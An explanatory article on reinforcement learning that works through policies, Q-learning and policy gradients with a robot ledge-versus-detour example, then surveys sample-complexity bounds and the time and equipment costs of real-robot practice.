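# Learning Decision Rules from Real Trials or from Simulation in Reinforcement Learning, and What Each Costs

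## Decision rules and the experience they are learned from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. The program is never told which action was right, unlike in supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer. It becomes more likely to take actions that lead to high reward and less likely to take those that lead to low reward, until it has a rule that assigns an action to every situation it meets. Researchers have applied the method to backgammon, Go, robot control and energy storage.

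The trials can take place in the world, where equipment wears out and a mistake can break something, or in a simulator, a program that takes a situation and an action and computes what happens next. A simulated fall breaks nothing, but if the simulator computes falls incorrectly, the error can end up in the decision rule and affect how the robot acts in the world.

### A rule in place of a calculation

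The learned rule is called a policy. In its simplest form, a policy is a table that lists an action for each situation. A textbook example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and can tell only whether its battery is high or low. Its whole policy may be to search for cans when the battery is high and return to the charger when it is low. A walking robot has far too many combinations of joint angles and speeds for a table, so engineers instead use a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A policy may also give each action a probability and choose among them at random.

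Psychologists would call a policy a set of stimulus-response rules. When the battery reads low, the can-collecting robot looks up "low" and drives to the charger, without computing how many cans it will forgo or how much harm a breakdown in the corridor would do. A policy is a heuristic in the sense that it quickly maps a situation to an action and does not work out consequences at the moment of acting. The consequences of earlier actions shaped the policy during training, and their effect is now stored only in the entries of a table or the settings of a network.

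A planner has a model of its environment that predicts the next situation and reward from the present situation and a candidate action. Before acting, it runs through possible futures and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. This takes time at every decision and works poorly if the model is poor, but it lets the planner respond at once to a new fact. If someone moves a robot's charger and corrects the map, the planner takes the new route straight away, while a policy without planning keeps sending the robot to the old spot until further trials change it. The two approaches can also be combined. A chess player looks some moves ahead and then judges the resulting position at a glance, and some game-playing programs do much the same.

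### From puzzle boxes to matchboxes

The idea that success strengthens a response predates computers. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes whose doors opened when the cat clawed a loop, pressed a lever or pulled a string, and he timed each escape. One cat took 160 seconds on its first trial, 30 on its second and 90 on its third, then 5 to 10 seconds on each of the last eight of its 24 trials. This uneven decline looks more like a habit slowly strengthening than an animal suddenly grasping how the latch works.

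Thorndike opened another of his boxes himself whenever the cat licked its fur. Licking did nothing to open the door, yet the cats came to lick themselves soon after he put them in, and with repetition the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head. The reward had strengthened whatever behavior came just before it. In 1911 he stated the general principle as the law of effect. If satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly tied to the situation and more likely when that situation returns; if discomfort follows, the tie weakens. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

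The computer scientist Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the word "reinforcement" to experimental psychology, where it means an event that, in the proper relation to a response, makes the response more likely in the same situation. He notes that the term "reinforcement learning" came from theorists and that psychologists do not use it.

In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, the British computer scientist Donald Michie (1963) describes MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that applied the law of effect to learn noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face, though a later magazine account, Chalkdust's *Menace*, puts the number of boxes at 304. Each box held coloured beads, with a colour for each available move. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position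 and tilted it forward, and the colour of the first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determined the square. When the game ended, the operator added beads of the chosen colour to each box used, three after a win and one after a draw. After a defeat, the operator removed the played bead from each of those boxes.

The opening box started with four beads in each of three colours, so each opening move had a chance of 4 in 12. One win raised the chosen move's chance to 7 in 15, or 47%, and one defeat lowered it to 3 in 11, or 27%. Boxes for the machine's fourth move started with only one bead per colour. With three squares to choose from, a win there raised the move's chance from 1 in 3 to 4 in 6, and a defeat removed the move permanently. Michie wanted results to affect late moves more than early ones because he thought a late move was probably more responsible for the result. Each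 box represents a position and holds beads for the possible moves, but nothing in it represents a threat, a plan or an opponent.

Michie also simulated the essentials of the matchbox machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, with help from an engineer at its maker, Ferranti. The computer played both sides at about a game a second. In this version, a good result multiplied the odds of the chosen move. A multiplier of 2 turned odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, raising the move's probability from 40% to 57%. When both sides learned, they came close to expert play after a few hundred games, which took only minutes. But fast simulation did not guarantee a good rule. In two runs against an opponent that moved at random, the learner never became faultless. Michie thought the reinforcements were too strong, so the program formed strong preferences too early and never fully unlearned them.

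Noughts and crosses is easy to simulate because, unlike slopes, gearboxes and people, it has short and complete rules, so a simulated board behaves exactly like a paper one. Only the opponent's behaviour is uncertain. Michie pointed out that an expert opponent keeps the game to a small part of the possible positions, while a random player leads the learner into far more of them and makes the task much harder.

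### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation, the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and a new state. A finite process of this kind consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a set of possible rewards, and a function

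p(s′, r | s, a),

the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with reward *r*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. In practice that is a demand on how engineers describe the state. If the state of a moving cart includes its position but leaves out its speed, the same state and the same push can lead to quite different places, and the description fails the test.

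An agent's environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. For a robot, this includes its own motors, gears, battery and sensors, so a simulation of the environment has to model the robot's body as well as the floor beneath it.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if one step later and about 3.5 if ten steps later. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, so discounting keeps the sum finite even for a task with no end.

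The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state onward if it follows a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action once and following the policy from then on. When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, recharging can have a lower immediate reward than searching but a higher value. The robot earns nothing while driving to its charger, whereas a search might turn up a can. But the search might also drain the battery, a failure that the textbook version scores at −3, and a charged robot can go on collecting. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state, and every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy. Most learning algorithms estimate values from trials.

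### A ledge and a detour

Suppose that a robot has to cross a site and can take either of two routes. A narrow ledge brings a reward of 10 on arrival, but the robot may fall, and a fall scores −100. A detour is slower and perfectly safe, and brings a sure 6. There is one decision and one result, so discounting plays no part. If the probability of a fall is *p*, the ledge is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

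The two routes are worth the same when 10 − 110*p* = 6, or *p* = 4/110, about 3.6%. The ledge is the better choice when *p* is lower than this, and the detour when it is higher. Suppose *p* is actually 5%. The ledge is then worth 4.5 and the detour 6, so a robot that habitually takes the ledge earns 1.5 less per trip on average than it would on the detour. Anyone who knew *p* could choose the better route with this calculation, but neither the robot nor its designer knows it.

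The designer chose the score of −100 for a fall, and the right route depends on that choice. If a fall scored −50 instead, the ledge would be worth 7 at the same 5% risk, and it would be the right route. A reward function specifies what the owner wants, including how much the owner minds a broken robot, and the learning process optimizes it exactly as written.

Evidence about *p* can come from real experience, by sending the robot across the ledge and seeing what happens. One run of a policy through an environment is called a rollout. Some rollouts must include actions that do not look best at the time, because a robot that always takes the detour after one early fall will never learn how unlucky that fall was. Trying such actions to gain information is called exploration.

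Simulated experience comes from a program that models the task, such as a robot walking along a ledge. The learner can treat it exactly like real experience, as a stream of states, actions and rewards. Many simulators can also start a trial from any state, such as halfway along the ledge with one foot slipping, whereas a real robot has to walk there first.

Recorded experience is a log of what an earlier policy or a human operator did and what happened next. Learning from it puts no equipment at further risk. But the log covers only actions that were tried, so a year of logs from a robot that always took the detour contains no information about *p*.

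Learners also differ in how they use their experience. Model-free methods estimate the value of actions, or adjust the policy, directly from results. Model-based methods first estimate how the environment behaves and then calculate what to do. Suppose the robot has crossed the ledge 100 times and fallen five times. A model-free learner averages the 100 scores and gets 4.5. A model-based learner estimates p = 5%, puts it into the formula and also gets 4.5. If the owner then finds a cheaper repair shop and rescores a fall at −50, the model-based learner can immediately recalculate the ledge's value as 7 and switch to it. The model-free learner has only its old average and needs new crossings to revise it.

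"Model-free" describes the method of learning, so the trials can be real or simulated, and much model-free learning happens inside simulators. The simulator supplies the results of actions, and the learner never uses the equations that produced them. Researchers call a simulator that was itself learned from data a world model.

Real crossings reflect the true fall probability, but each one takes time and wears the robot, and one in twenty ends in a fall. This is why there is interest in sample efficiency, which is how much a method learns from a given number of trials. Simulated crossings take so little computing time that a designer can run a million overnight, but they measure the fall probability in the program. The difference between the program and the world is called the reality gap. If it puts the simulated fall probability below 3.6%, the million crossings will favour the ledge, and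 running another million will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

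## How trial and error forms a rule

A robot at the fork between the ledge and the detour must choose using only its past scores. Q-learning, probably the best-known method for turning such scores into a rule, keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state and corrects one estimate after every step. The policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate in each state. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. According to Royal Holloway, the London college where he became a professor, the method was attractive because it could in principle learn optimal control directly, without a model of the transition probabilities or the expected rewards.

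### One correction at a time

The estimates form a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each pair of a state and an action. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. Q-learning then changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The prediction error is the target minus the old entry, which is how much better or worse the step turned out than predicted. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. At 0 the entry never changes, and at 1 the target replaces it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, write the same update as a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the old entry and α on the target.

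The robot starts with both routes' entries at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. A trip has no later states to value, so the target is the score. The first safe crossing of the ledge scores 10, so the error is 10 and the ledge's entry rises to 1.0. The second gives an error of 9 and raises the entry to 1.9. On the third crossing the robot falls and scores −100. The error is −101.9, and the entry drops to 1.9 − 10.19 = −8.29. The detour's entry is still 0, so a robot that picks the route with the higher entry switches to the detour. It then scores 6 on every trip, and the detour's entry rises to 0.6, then 1.14, and continues towards 6.

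With the 5% risk of a fall assumed earlier, the detour is the right choice, but the robot reached it by luck. The ledge is worth 4.5, while its entry in the robot's table is −8.29. If the risk were only 1%, the ledge would be worth 8.9, and the same three crossings would have steered the robot away from the better route. Raising the entry from −8.29 to above 6 would take 15 safe crossings in a row, but a robot that always follows its table will not cross the ledge again.

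### How a reward travels back

Most tasks require a sequence of actions before any reward arrives. Suppose a robot must take three steps along a corridor, and only the last step brings a reward, of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5 to keep the numbers readable. The robot walks the corridor repeatedly, updating each entry as it goes.

| After trip | First step | Second step | Last step |
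|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trip, the entries for the first two steps stay at 0 because every later entry is still 0 when the robot passes them. On the second trip, the second step leads to a state that now has a value of 5, so the entry for that step rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. The entry for the first step changes only on the third trip. Value moves back one step per trip, so in a corridor of 20 steps the first entry stays at 0 until the twentieth trip.

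Neuroscientists have recorded a similar pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. These neurons fired when a monkey unexpectedly received juice. After the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal level. This pattern matches a prediction error, which is positive when a reward is unexpected, zero when it is fully expected, and negative when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

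Q-learning's target uses the best next action, so the method estimates the value of acting well from the next state on, whatever the agent does there. It can therefore learn from exploratory actions or from a log of what a human operator did. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action actually taken, so its value estimates near a cliff reflect the risk that an exploratory step will go over the edge.

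### When the estimates settle

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the table has a separate entry for each state-action pair. According to Tsitsiklis's later, more general treatment, the proof covers discounted problems and undiscounted ones in which every policy eventually reaches a state where costs stop. Random costs must stay within fixed limits.

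The learning rate also has to shrink at the right speed. The rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the entry can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise fades. A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit meets both conditions, and in the ledge problem it makes the entry a plain average of the scores. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the condition on squares, so the ledge's entry would keep fluctuating around 4.5 with a standard deviation of about 5.5, repeatedly crossing the detour's value of 6. Engineers often use constant rates anyway, because a shrinking rate makes the agent adapt more and more slowly to changes in its environment.

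Learning that converges in the limit can still be hopelessly slow. For a learning rate of 1/*n*, the guarantee that Li and colleagues list from earlier work contains a factor of 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ), which is about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and has 31 digits when γ is 0.99. A learning rate of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)*n*), which shrinks more slowly at first, removes this factor.

### Raising the odds of what worked

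A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. After a trial, it raises the probability of an action that did better than a baseline, usually an average of recent returns, and lowers the probability of one that did worse. MENACE used a crude version of this. It added a bead after a draw and removed one after a defeat, so its baseline was fixed somewhere between the two.

For the two routes, a single number θ (theta) is enough to describe the policy. Let the probability of choosing the ledge be π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 means an even chance. After a trip with return *G*, and with baseline *b*, the update is

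θ ← θ + α (G − b)(1 − π) if the robot took the ledge,

θ ← θ − α (G − b) π if it took the detour.

The factors 1 − π and −π are the slopes of the logarithm of the chosen route's probability. A step in their direction makes the choice just taken more likely. The sign of G − b determines whether the update goes in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far.

In this example, θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the baseline is 5. A safe crossing scores 5 above the baseline and moves θ to 0.25, which raises the chance of taking the ledge from 50% to 56%. A fall on the next trip scores 105 below the baseline, which lowers θ to about −4.3 and the chance of taking the ledge to 1.3%. Like the Q-learning table, the policy has changed much too far in response to one event.

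On average, though, it moves the right way. At θ = 0 the expected value of (G − b) times the slope is

½ × ½ × (4.5 − b) − ½ × ½ × (6 − b) = −0.375,

so each trip lowers θ by 0.0375 on average. The baseline has cancelled out. It has no effect on the average direction, but it can greatly reduce the scatter. With *b* = 0, a detour worth 6 and a safe crossing worth 10 would both raise the odds of whatever the robot happened to choose, and only many trials would show that one of them deserved it less.

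An actor-critic method learns the baseline. Its critic estimates the value of each state from prediction errors, and its actor uses those errors to adjust the action probabilities. Such methods are suited to controlling a motor that can apply any torque within a range, because they do not need to search an infinite set of actions for the one with the highest value.

Policy gradient methods tend to need many new trials because their formula applies only to actions chosen by the current policy. After a few updates, the policy has changed too much for the old trials to be used directly. Reweighting can correct for this by making a trial that is ten times as likely under the new policy as under the old one count ten times as much. But a trial's weight is the product of the ratios for each of its actions, so when trials are long, a few can have very large weights and dominate the estimate.

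### Networks in place of tables

When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network computes the action values or action probabilities using adjustable weights. The updates work as before, except that the program changes the weights to move the output towards the target. Since all states share the weights, a fall at one point on the ledge also lowers the estimates for nearby points. This reduces the number of trials needed if the nearby points are alike, but introduces errors if they differ.

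Watkins and Dayan's guarantee does not extend to such networks, because the states no longer have separate entries. Correcting the estimate for one state shifts the targets for others, so the estimates can oscillate or grow without limit. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported a network trained by Q-learning that played 49 Atari games at a level comparable to a professional games tester. To steady the learning, the program stored past steps and trained on random samples of them, since successive frames of a game are nearly identical. It also took its targets from an older copy of the network, which it replaced only occasionally.

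Developers use the same loop to train language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a common version, the model writes several answers to one question and a program scores them, for instance by checking the result or running the code. Sometimes a second network sets the score by predicting which answer people would prefer. If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average of 0.25 can serve as the baseline. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the wrong answers less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

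### Delay, noise and exploration

The credit assignment problem is working out which action deserves the credit or blame for a later result. A robot that falls on its fortieth step may have misplaced its foot on its thirtieth. A 500-token answer may fail because of one bad step, yet the simplest version of trial-and-error learning penalizes all 500 tokens equally. When every action before the result gets the same adjustment, the effects on irrelevant actions cancel out only over many trials. One-step Q-learning is more selective, but it needs as many visits as there are steps to pass information about the result back to the first action. Intermediate methods look several steps ahead before updating, which passes the information back faster but adds more noise from the steps in between.

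Noise alone would make it necessary to try the ledge many times before judging it. A crossing scores either 10 or −100, and with a 5% chance of a fall, the standard deviation of a single score is about 24. After 100 crossings, the average still has a standard error of 2.4, which is larger than the difference of 1.5 between the routes. Reducing the standard error to half that difference takes about 1,000 crossings, some 50 of which end in a fall. Rare events with large penalties are slow to learn about because almost every trial gives the same score, and the estimate depends heavily on the few that don't.

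The robot must also choose to make those crossings. The simplest way to arrange this is the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, under which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. At ε = 0.1, a robot that prefers the detour takes the ledge on one trip in 20, because half of its random picks are the detour. It would need 20,000 trips to make the 1,000 crossings. Unless someone lowers ε, the robot keeps exploring after it has learned the right answer and loses an average of 0.075 per trip.

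Random choice works badly when success needs a particular sequence of actions. For example, an agent might face a corridor of *n* doors. At each door, one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start, and it gets a reward only for passing the last door. An agent that chooses at random needs 2^(n+1) − 2 actions on average to get through, the same as the expected number of coin tosses needed to get *n* heads in a row. At one action per second, that is about 34 minutes for 10 doors, 24 days for 20 and 68 years for 30.

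The ε-greedy rule does not help, because until the agent first reaches the reward, all the entries are 0 and every choice is a tie. Adding a small reward for going back makes the problem worse. Going back soon has the higher value in the table, so an agent with ε = 0.1 moves forward at each door with probability 5%. Its chance of passing ten doors in a row is about one in ten trillion.

Optimism works much better in the corridor. The designer starts every entry at the highest value any action could have. Each disappointing result lowers an entry, so the actions the agent has tried least look best, and it moves into unfamiliar parts of the corridor instead of wandering near the start. The number of actions it needs then grows as a power of *n*, which makes a corridor with 30 doors practical to learn rather than impossible.

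However, high starting values encourage exploration only temporarily. If both routes start at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, one detour lowers its entry to 9.6. The robot then switches to the ledge and stays there, because each safe crossing leaves the ledge's entry at 10. The first fall lowers that entry to −1. The detour's entry never drops below 6, so the robot never tries the ledge again.

A more durable form of optimism adds a bonus to each estimate, such as c√(ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of trips, *n* is the number of times the robot has taken that route, and *c* is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the robot takes a route more often and grows slowly while the robot takes others, so the robot eventually tries the ledge again. This favors the routes the agent knows least about, which is harmless in a board game but could destroy a robot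 on a real ledge.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Theorists have asked how many samples any method needs when exploration is not a problem. They assume a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) analysed a procedure that draws the same number of samples from each state-action pair and estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. It then computes action values from those estimates by sweeping repeatedly through the table.

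The number of samples that guarantees every action value to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ (delta), is of the order

N / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

multiplied by a logarithm of N/δ. Here *N* is the number of state-action pairs, and ε is the permitted error, not the exploration probability. For 100 pairs, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, this gives 100 × 1,000 × 100, or ten million samples. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value can be at most 10, and an error of 0.1 is 1% of that range. The computation afterwards is cheap, as 61 sweeps through the table are enough.

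ε is squared because halving a statistical error takes four times the data. The cube comes from small errors building up over time, as the problems that Azar and colleagues constructed for their lower bound show. In the central states of these problems, the agent earns 1 per step for as long as it remains, and it remains with probability *p* at each step, so each state's value is 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.9, the construction sets *p* to about 0.963, which gives a value of 7.5. Overestimating *p* by 0.01 raises the estimated value to about 8.04. To reduce the standard error of the value to 0.1, the learner has to estimate *p* to within about 0.002, which takes some 9,000 samples from this one state.

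In these problems, the number of samples needed grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). The sensitivity of the value to *p* in general grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which alone would make the number of samples grow with the fourth power. The exponent falls to three because *p* is close to 1, and outcomes with a probability close to 1 vary less from sample to sample. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore increases the number of samples from ten million to ten billion. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a controller that acts 50 times a second looks only about two seconds ahead.

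Ten million is a scaling figure, not a forecast for any particular task. With the constants in Azar and colleagues' guarantee and a 5% chance of failure, the number is about seven billion. Their lower bound has the same form but, ignoring logarithms, is about 550,000 times smaller. The bounds are therefore a good guide to how the requirement grows with the length of the task, but a poor guide to its absolute size.

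Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the expanded 2013 version of the lower-bound proof and give a new proof for plans that fix the number of samples per state-action pair in advance. They also show that the same order of samples is enough to find a near-optimal policy, which is what a user usually wants, even when a large error is acceptable. They cite a 2020 lower bound by Feng and colleagues that has the same cubic dependence on 1/(1 − γ), though with a smaller logarithm, and applies to learners that choose each sample based on the previous ones. The cubic dependence therefore looks secure.

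Q-learning needs more samples than this procedure. Li and colleagues proved that the number is proportional to the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 million in the same example. They built a problem with four states and two actions in which Q-learning cannot avoid needing the extra samples.

The maximum in the update formula causes this. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates are noisy, some estimates are above 0, and the maximum picks one of those. The target is then too high, and the excess passes back from state to state along with the real rewards. When each state has only one action, there is nothing to maximize, and Li and colleagues found that the requirement drops to the cube.

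Double Q-learning addresses the overestimation bias by keeping two tables, one to pick the best action and the other to supply its value. Li and colleagues noted that nobody had proved whether this reduces the number of samples needed. A different variant, which reduces the variance of the updates, needs a number of samples that grows with only the cube of the effective horizon. Model-free learning therefore does not inherently need the extra factor, although the textbook version of Q-learning does.

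The bound's assumptions matter as much as its exponent. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1. The ledge's scores run from −100 to 10, and rescaling them to that range would shrink the difference between the routes from 1.5 to about 0.014. The bound also treats every state-action pair as separate, whereas a network that generalizes well may need far fewer samples. Finally, it describes the hardest problems of a given size, and many real problems are easier.

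Azar and colleagues leave out exploration. A simulator can supply 100,000 samples from any one state on request, but a real robot following its policy may seldom reach that state. At one sample a second, collecting even the ten million samples would take 116 days.

### When the outcome changes

These trials leave behind numbers that summarize past results without recording what the results were. Psychologists test for this kind of stored rule with outcome devaluation. They train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, they let the rats eat the pellets and then make the rats ill, so that they come to avoid that food. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and count the presses without delivering any pellets.

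The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rats could learn afresh that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, a rat can press less only if it connects the lever with the pellets and the pellets with the illness. In experiments that the psychologist Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed much as before because long training had made the action a habit.

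In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the change as a competition between a planner and a store of model-free values. In their account the brain runs both and follows whichever is less uncertain. Early in training that is the planner, which learns more from a few trials because each observation improves its model and it can combine observations made separately. The stored values are still unreliable, since reward has had little time to pass back to them. After hundreds of trials the stored values are accurate, but the planner still makes errors in working through long sequences, so the brain follows the stored values and behavior becomes habitual. The account fits Adams's result well, though his experiment does not show that rats compare uncertainties in this way.

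An artificial learner that has only the stored values behaves from the start like the overtrained rat. Suppose the robot has fully learned the three-step corridor, with values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and can instead take a detour worth 6. If the reward at the far end is then removed and the learning rate is still 0.5, the robot's next trip changes only the last value, from 10 to 5. The value of setting out is still 8.1 after the second trip. It falls to 7.09 after the third and 5.57 after the fourth, which is below the detour's 6, so the robot first chooses the detour on its fifth trip.

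A planner that knows the reward is gone compares 0 with 6 and does not set out. The model-free robot has walked the corridor four times without reward, and in a corridor of 20 steps it would have needed at least 20 trips before the value of setting out changed at all. A family of methods called Dyna can shorten this delay by rehearsing the change in a model between trips, but the learner then needs a model.

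## What real trials cost in time, equipment and labour

A learner that has no model to rehearse in needs another real trial for every correction. The time the robot spends acting is only part of what a trial costs. Someone has to put the robot and its objects back for the next attempt, motors and grippers wear out, failures lead to repairs, and a person often has to watch and score the result. If *m* robots share *n* trials, the elapsed time is roughly

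T = n(t + s + fd) / m,

where *t* is the length of a trial, *s* is the time needed for a reset, *f* is the fraction of trials that fail, and *d* is the delay after each failure.

### The bill for the ledge

As calculated earlier, it takes about 1,000 crossings to show that the ledge is the worse route. The figure is 1,020 if an observed fall rate of 5% must be two standard errors above the break-even rate. About 51 of those crossings end in a fall. Each crossing yields 1.5 less reward on average than the detour, so the test reduces total reward by about 1,500 units.

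Even then, the designer has only about a 50% chance of a clear answer, because about half the time the observed rate is below 5% and the difference falls short of two standard errors. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 2,750 crossings, with nearly 140 falls.

Suppose a crossing takes one minute, the walk back takes another, and each fall takes 30 minutes of recovery and repair. The 1,020 crossings then take 34 hours of walking and 25.5 hours of repairs, about 60 hours in all. Only one trial in twenty ends in a fall, but falls take up more than 40% of the time. Four robots could share the walking and finish it in 8.5 hours, but they would still fall 51 times in total, and a single technician would still need 25.5 hours for the repairs.

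Whether the test is worth the money depends on what the owner would have done without it. If the robot would have used the ledge anyway, the test adds no crossings, and switching to the detour afterwards gains 1.5 on every trip. If the owner would have chosen the detour, they spend 1,500 units only to confirm that the choice was right.

Large differences take far fewer trials to detect. If the ledge had a fall rate of 20%, about 24 crossings and five falls would reach two standard errors. Real practice is therefore feasible while a robot still makes frequent mistakes, but it takes many more trials when only rare ones remain.

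### Grasps by the hundred thousand

Some early projects saved labour by choosing tasks that robots could practise with little supervision. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described robot arms that used more than 800,000 grasp attempts to learn to pick objects out of bins. Between 6 and 14 arms worked at any one time over two months, and their gripper fingers wore unevenly. A neural network used the camera image to predict whether a proposed movement would lead to a successful grasp. In one test on unfamiliar objects the arms failed on 20% of their grasps, compared with 35% for a hand-designed controller.

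Two years later, a Google project called QT-Opt applied a form of Q-learning to the same job. Seven robots collected 580,000 grasps over four months. A policy trained on this log alone succeeded on 87% of test grasps with new objects. The robots then made another 28,000 grasps, less than 5% of the total, using the policy as it continued to learn, and the success rate rose to 96%. These grasps included the current policy's mistakes, which are rare in a log collected by older policies.

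Bin picking suits learning from real trials because the task nearly resets itself. The robot drops the object back into the bin, and cameras and gripper sensors show whether it was holding anything. Few other tasks are so convenient. A person or machine has to crumple a shirt before the robot can practise folding it again, or unplug a cable before the robot can practise plugging it in again.

### Practice that starts from a pretrained model

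By 2025 many robotics groups were starting practice with a vision-language-action model (VLA) instead of from scratch. A VLA is a large network, already trained on recorded data, that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It may already be able to pick up a plug and carry it to a socket, so practice only has to improve the parts it does badly.

*RL Token* (2026), by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, concentrated on the part of each task that needed the most precision. The robot drove small screws, fastened zip ties, and plugged in chargers and Ethernet cables. A whole attempt took 30 to 120 seconds, and the precise part lasted 5 to 20. For each task, the team recorded one to ten hours of people operating the robot remotely and trained the VLA on the recordings. They then froze the VLA and added a small actor-critic learner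 to adjust the VLA's proposed movements, with a penalty that kept the adjusted movements close to the proposed ones. The learner's input was the "RL token", a compressed version of the VLA's internal description of the scene.

The robot executes 50 commands a second, so the difficult part of a task contains 250 to 1,000 steps, with a single reward at the end. A learner that chose one command at a time would have to propagate value estimates back from that reward through every step. This learner chose ten commands at a time, which reduced the number of decisions to between 25 and 100. Two methods that chose one command at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of data. One of them, HIL-SERL, was designed for 10 commands a second and an arm confined to a small region, so its failure here is not evidence against it under those conditions.

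After 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, the new policy did the difficult part up to three times as fast as the VLA alone. In a screw-insertion test, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, half of the policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration, partly because it had learned to press and wiggle the plug, which no demonstrator had done.

This practice produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per experiment, excluding resets and other overhead. On the Ethernet task, five minutes of data were enough to beat the comparison policy, but collecting them took about 40 minutes, including overhead.

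Longer tasks need far more robot time. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, covers jobs that take 5 to 15 minutes, including folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Its method, RECAP, alternates between collecting a batch of attempts and retraining the model. A second network predicts how many steps remain in the task. If an action leads to more progress than this network predicted, the program labels it positive, and otherwise usually negative. The VLA trains on both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input. After training, it always receives the positive label when the robot performs a task. Failed attempts therefore still provide training data, which matters when each one takes several minutes.

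Each round of practice on box assembly consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human interventions. Even at five minutes each, 960 attempts take 80 robot-hours. Across the tasks, retraining took an average of about 200 more hours per round on a high-end processor. Successful box assemblies per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second, when the robot folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. On the espresso and mixed laundry tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

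### How much of the gain comes from practice

A robot whose training ends with real practice may owe much of its success to better use of recorded demonstrations. *GR-RL* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, reports the success rate at each stage of training for a two-armed robot that threads a shoelace through eyelets. Imitating all the human demonstrations gave 45.7%. Removing the parts where the demonstrator fumbled raised this to 61.6%, and adding mirror-image copies of the recordings raised it to 72.7%. Practice on the robot then raised the rate to 83.3%, adding 10.6 of the 37.6 percentage points gained.

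Before this practice, the robot made 673 attempts to initialize the critic. It then made about 120 more before the final test, based on the published update schedule. The success rate dipped at first, then rose above 90% in a running average of 24 attempts. That average covers too few attempts to be reliable, and the success rate in the final test was lower, at 83.3%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, found a similar split with a fleet of 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. A single VLA learned eight tasks. Four involved restocking shops, and the others were making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes. The VLA's average score was 0.76 after training on demonstrations alone and 0.88 after reinforcement learning on 652.5 hours of recordings that also included failures. Four hours of live practice, which gave about 60 robot-hours of data, raised it to 0.95. Nearly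 two-thirds of the gain therefore came before live practice began, though on the four long tasks live practice supplied about half of the gain.

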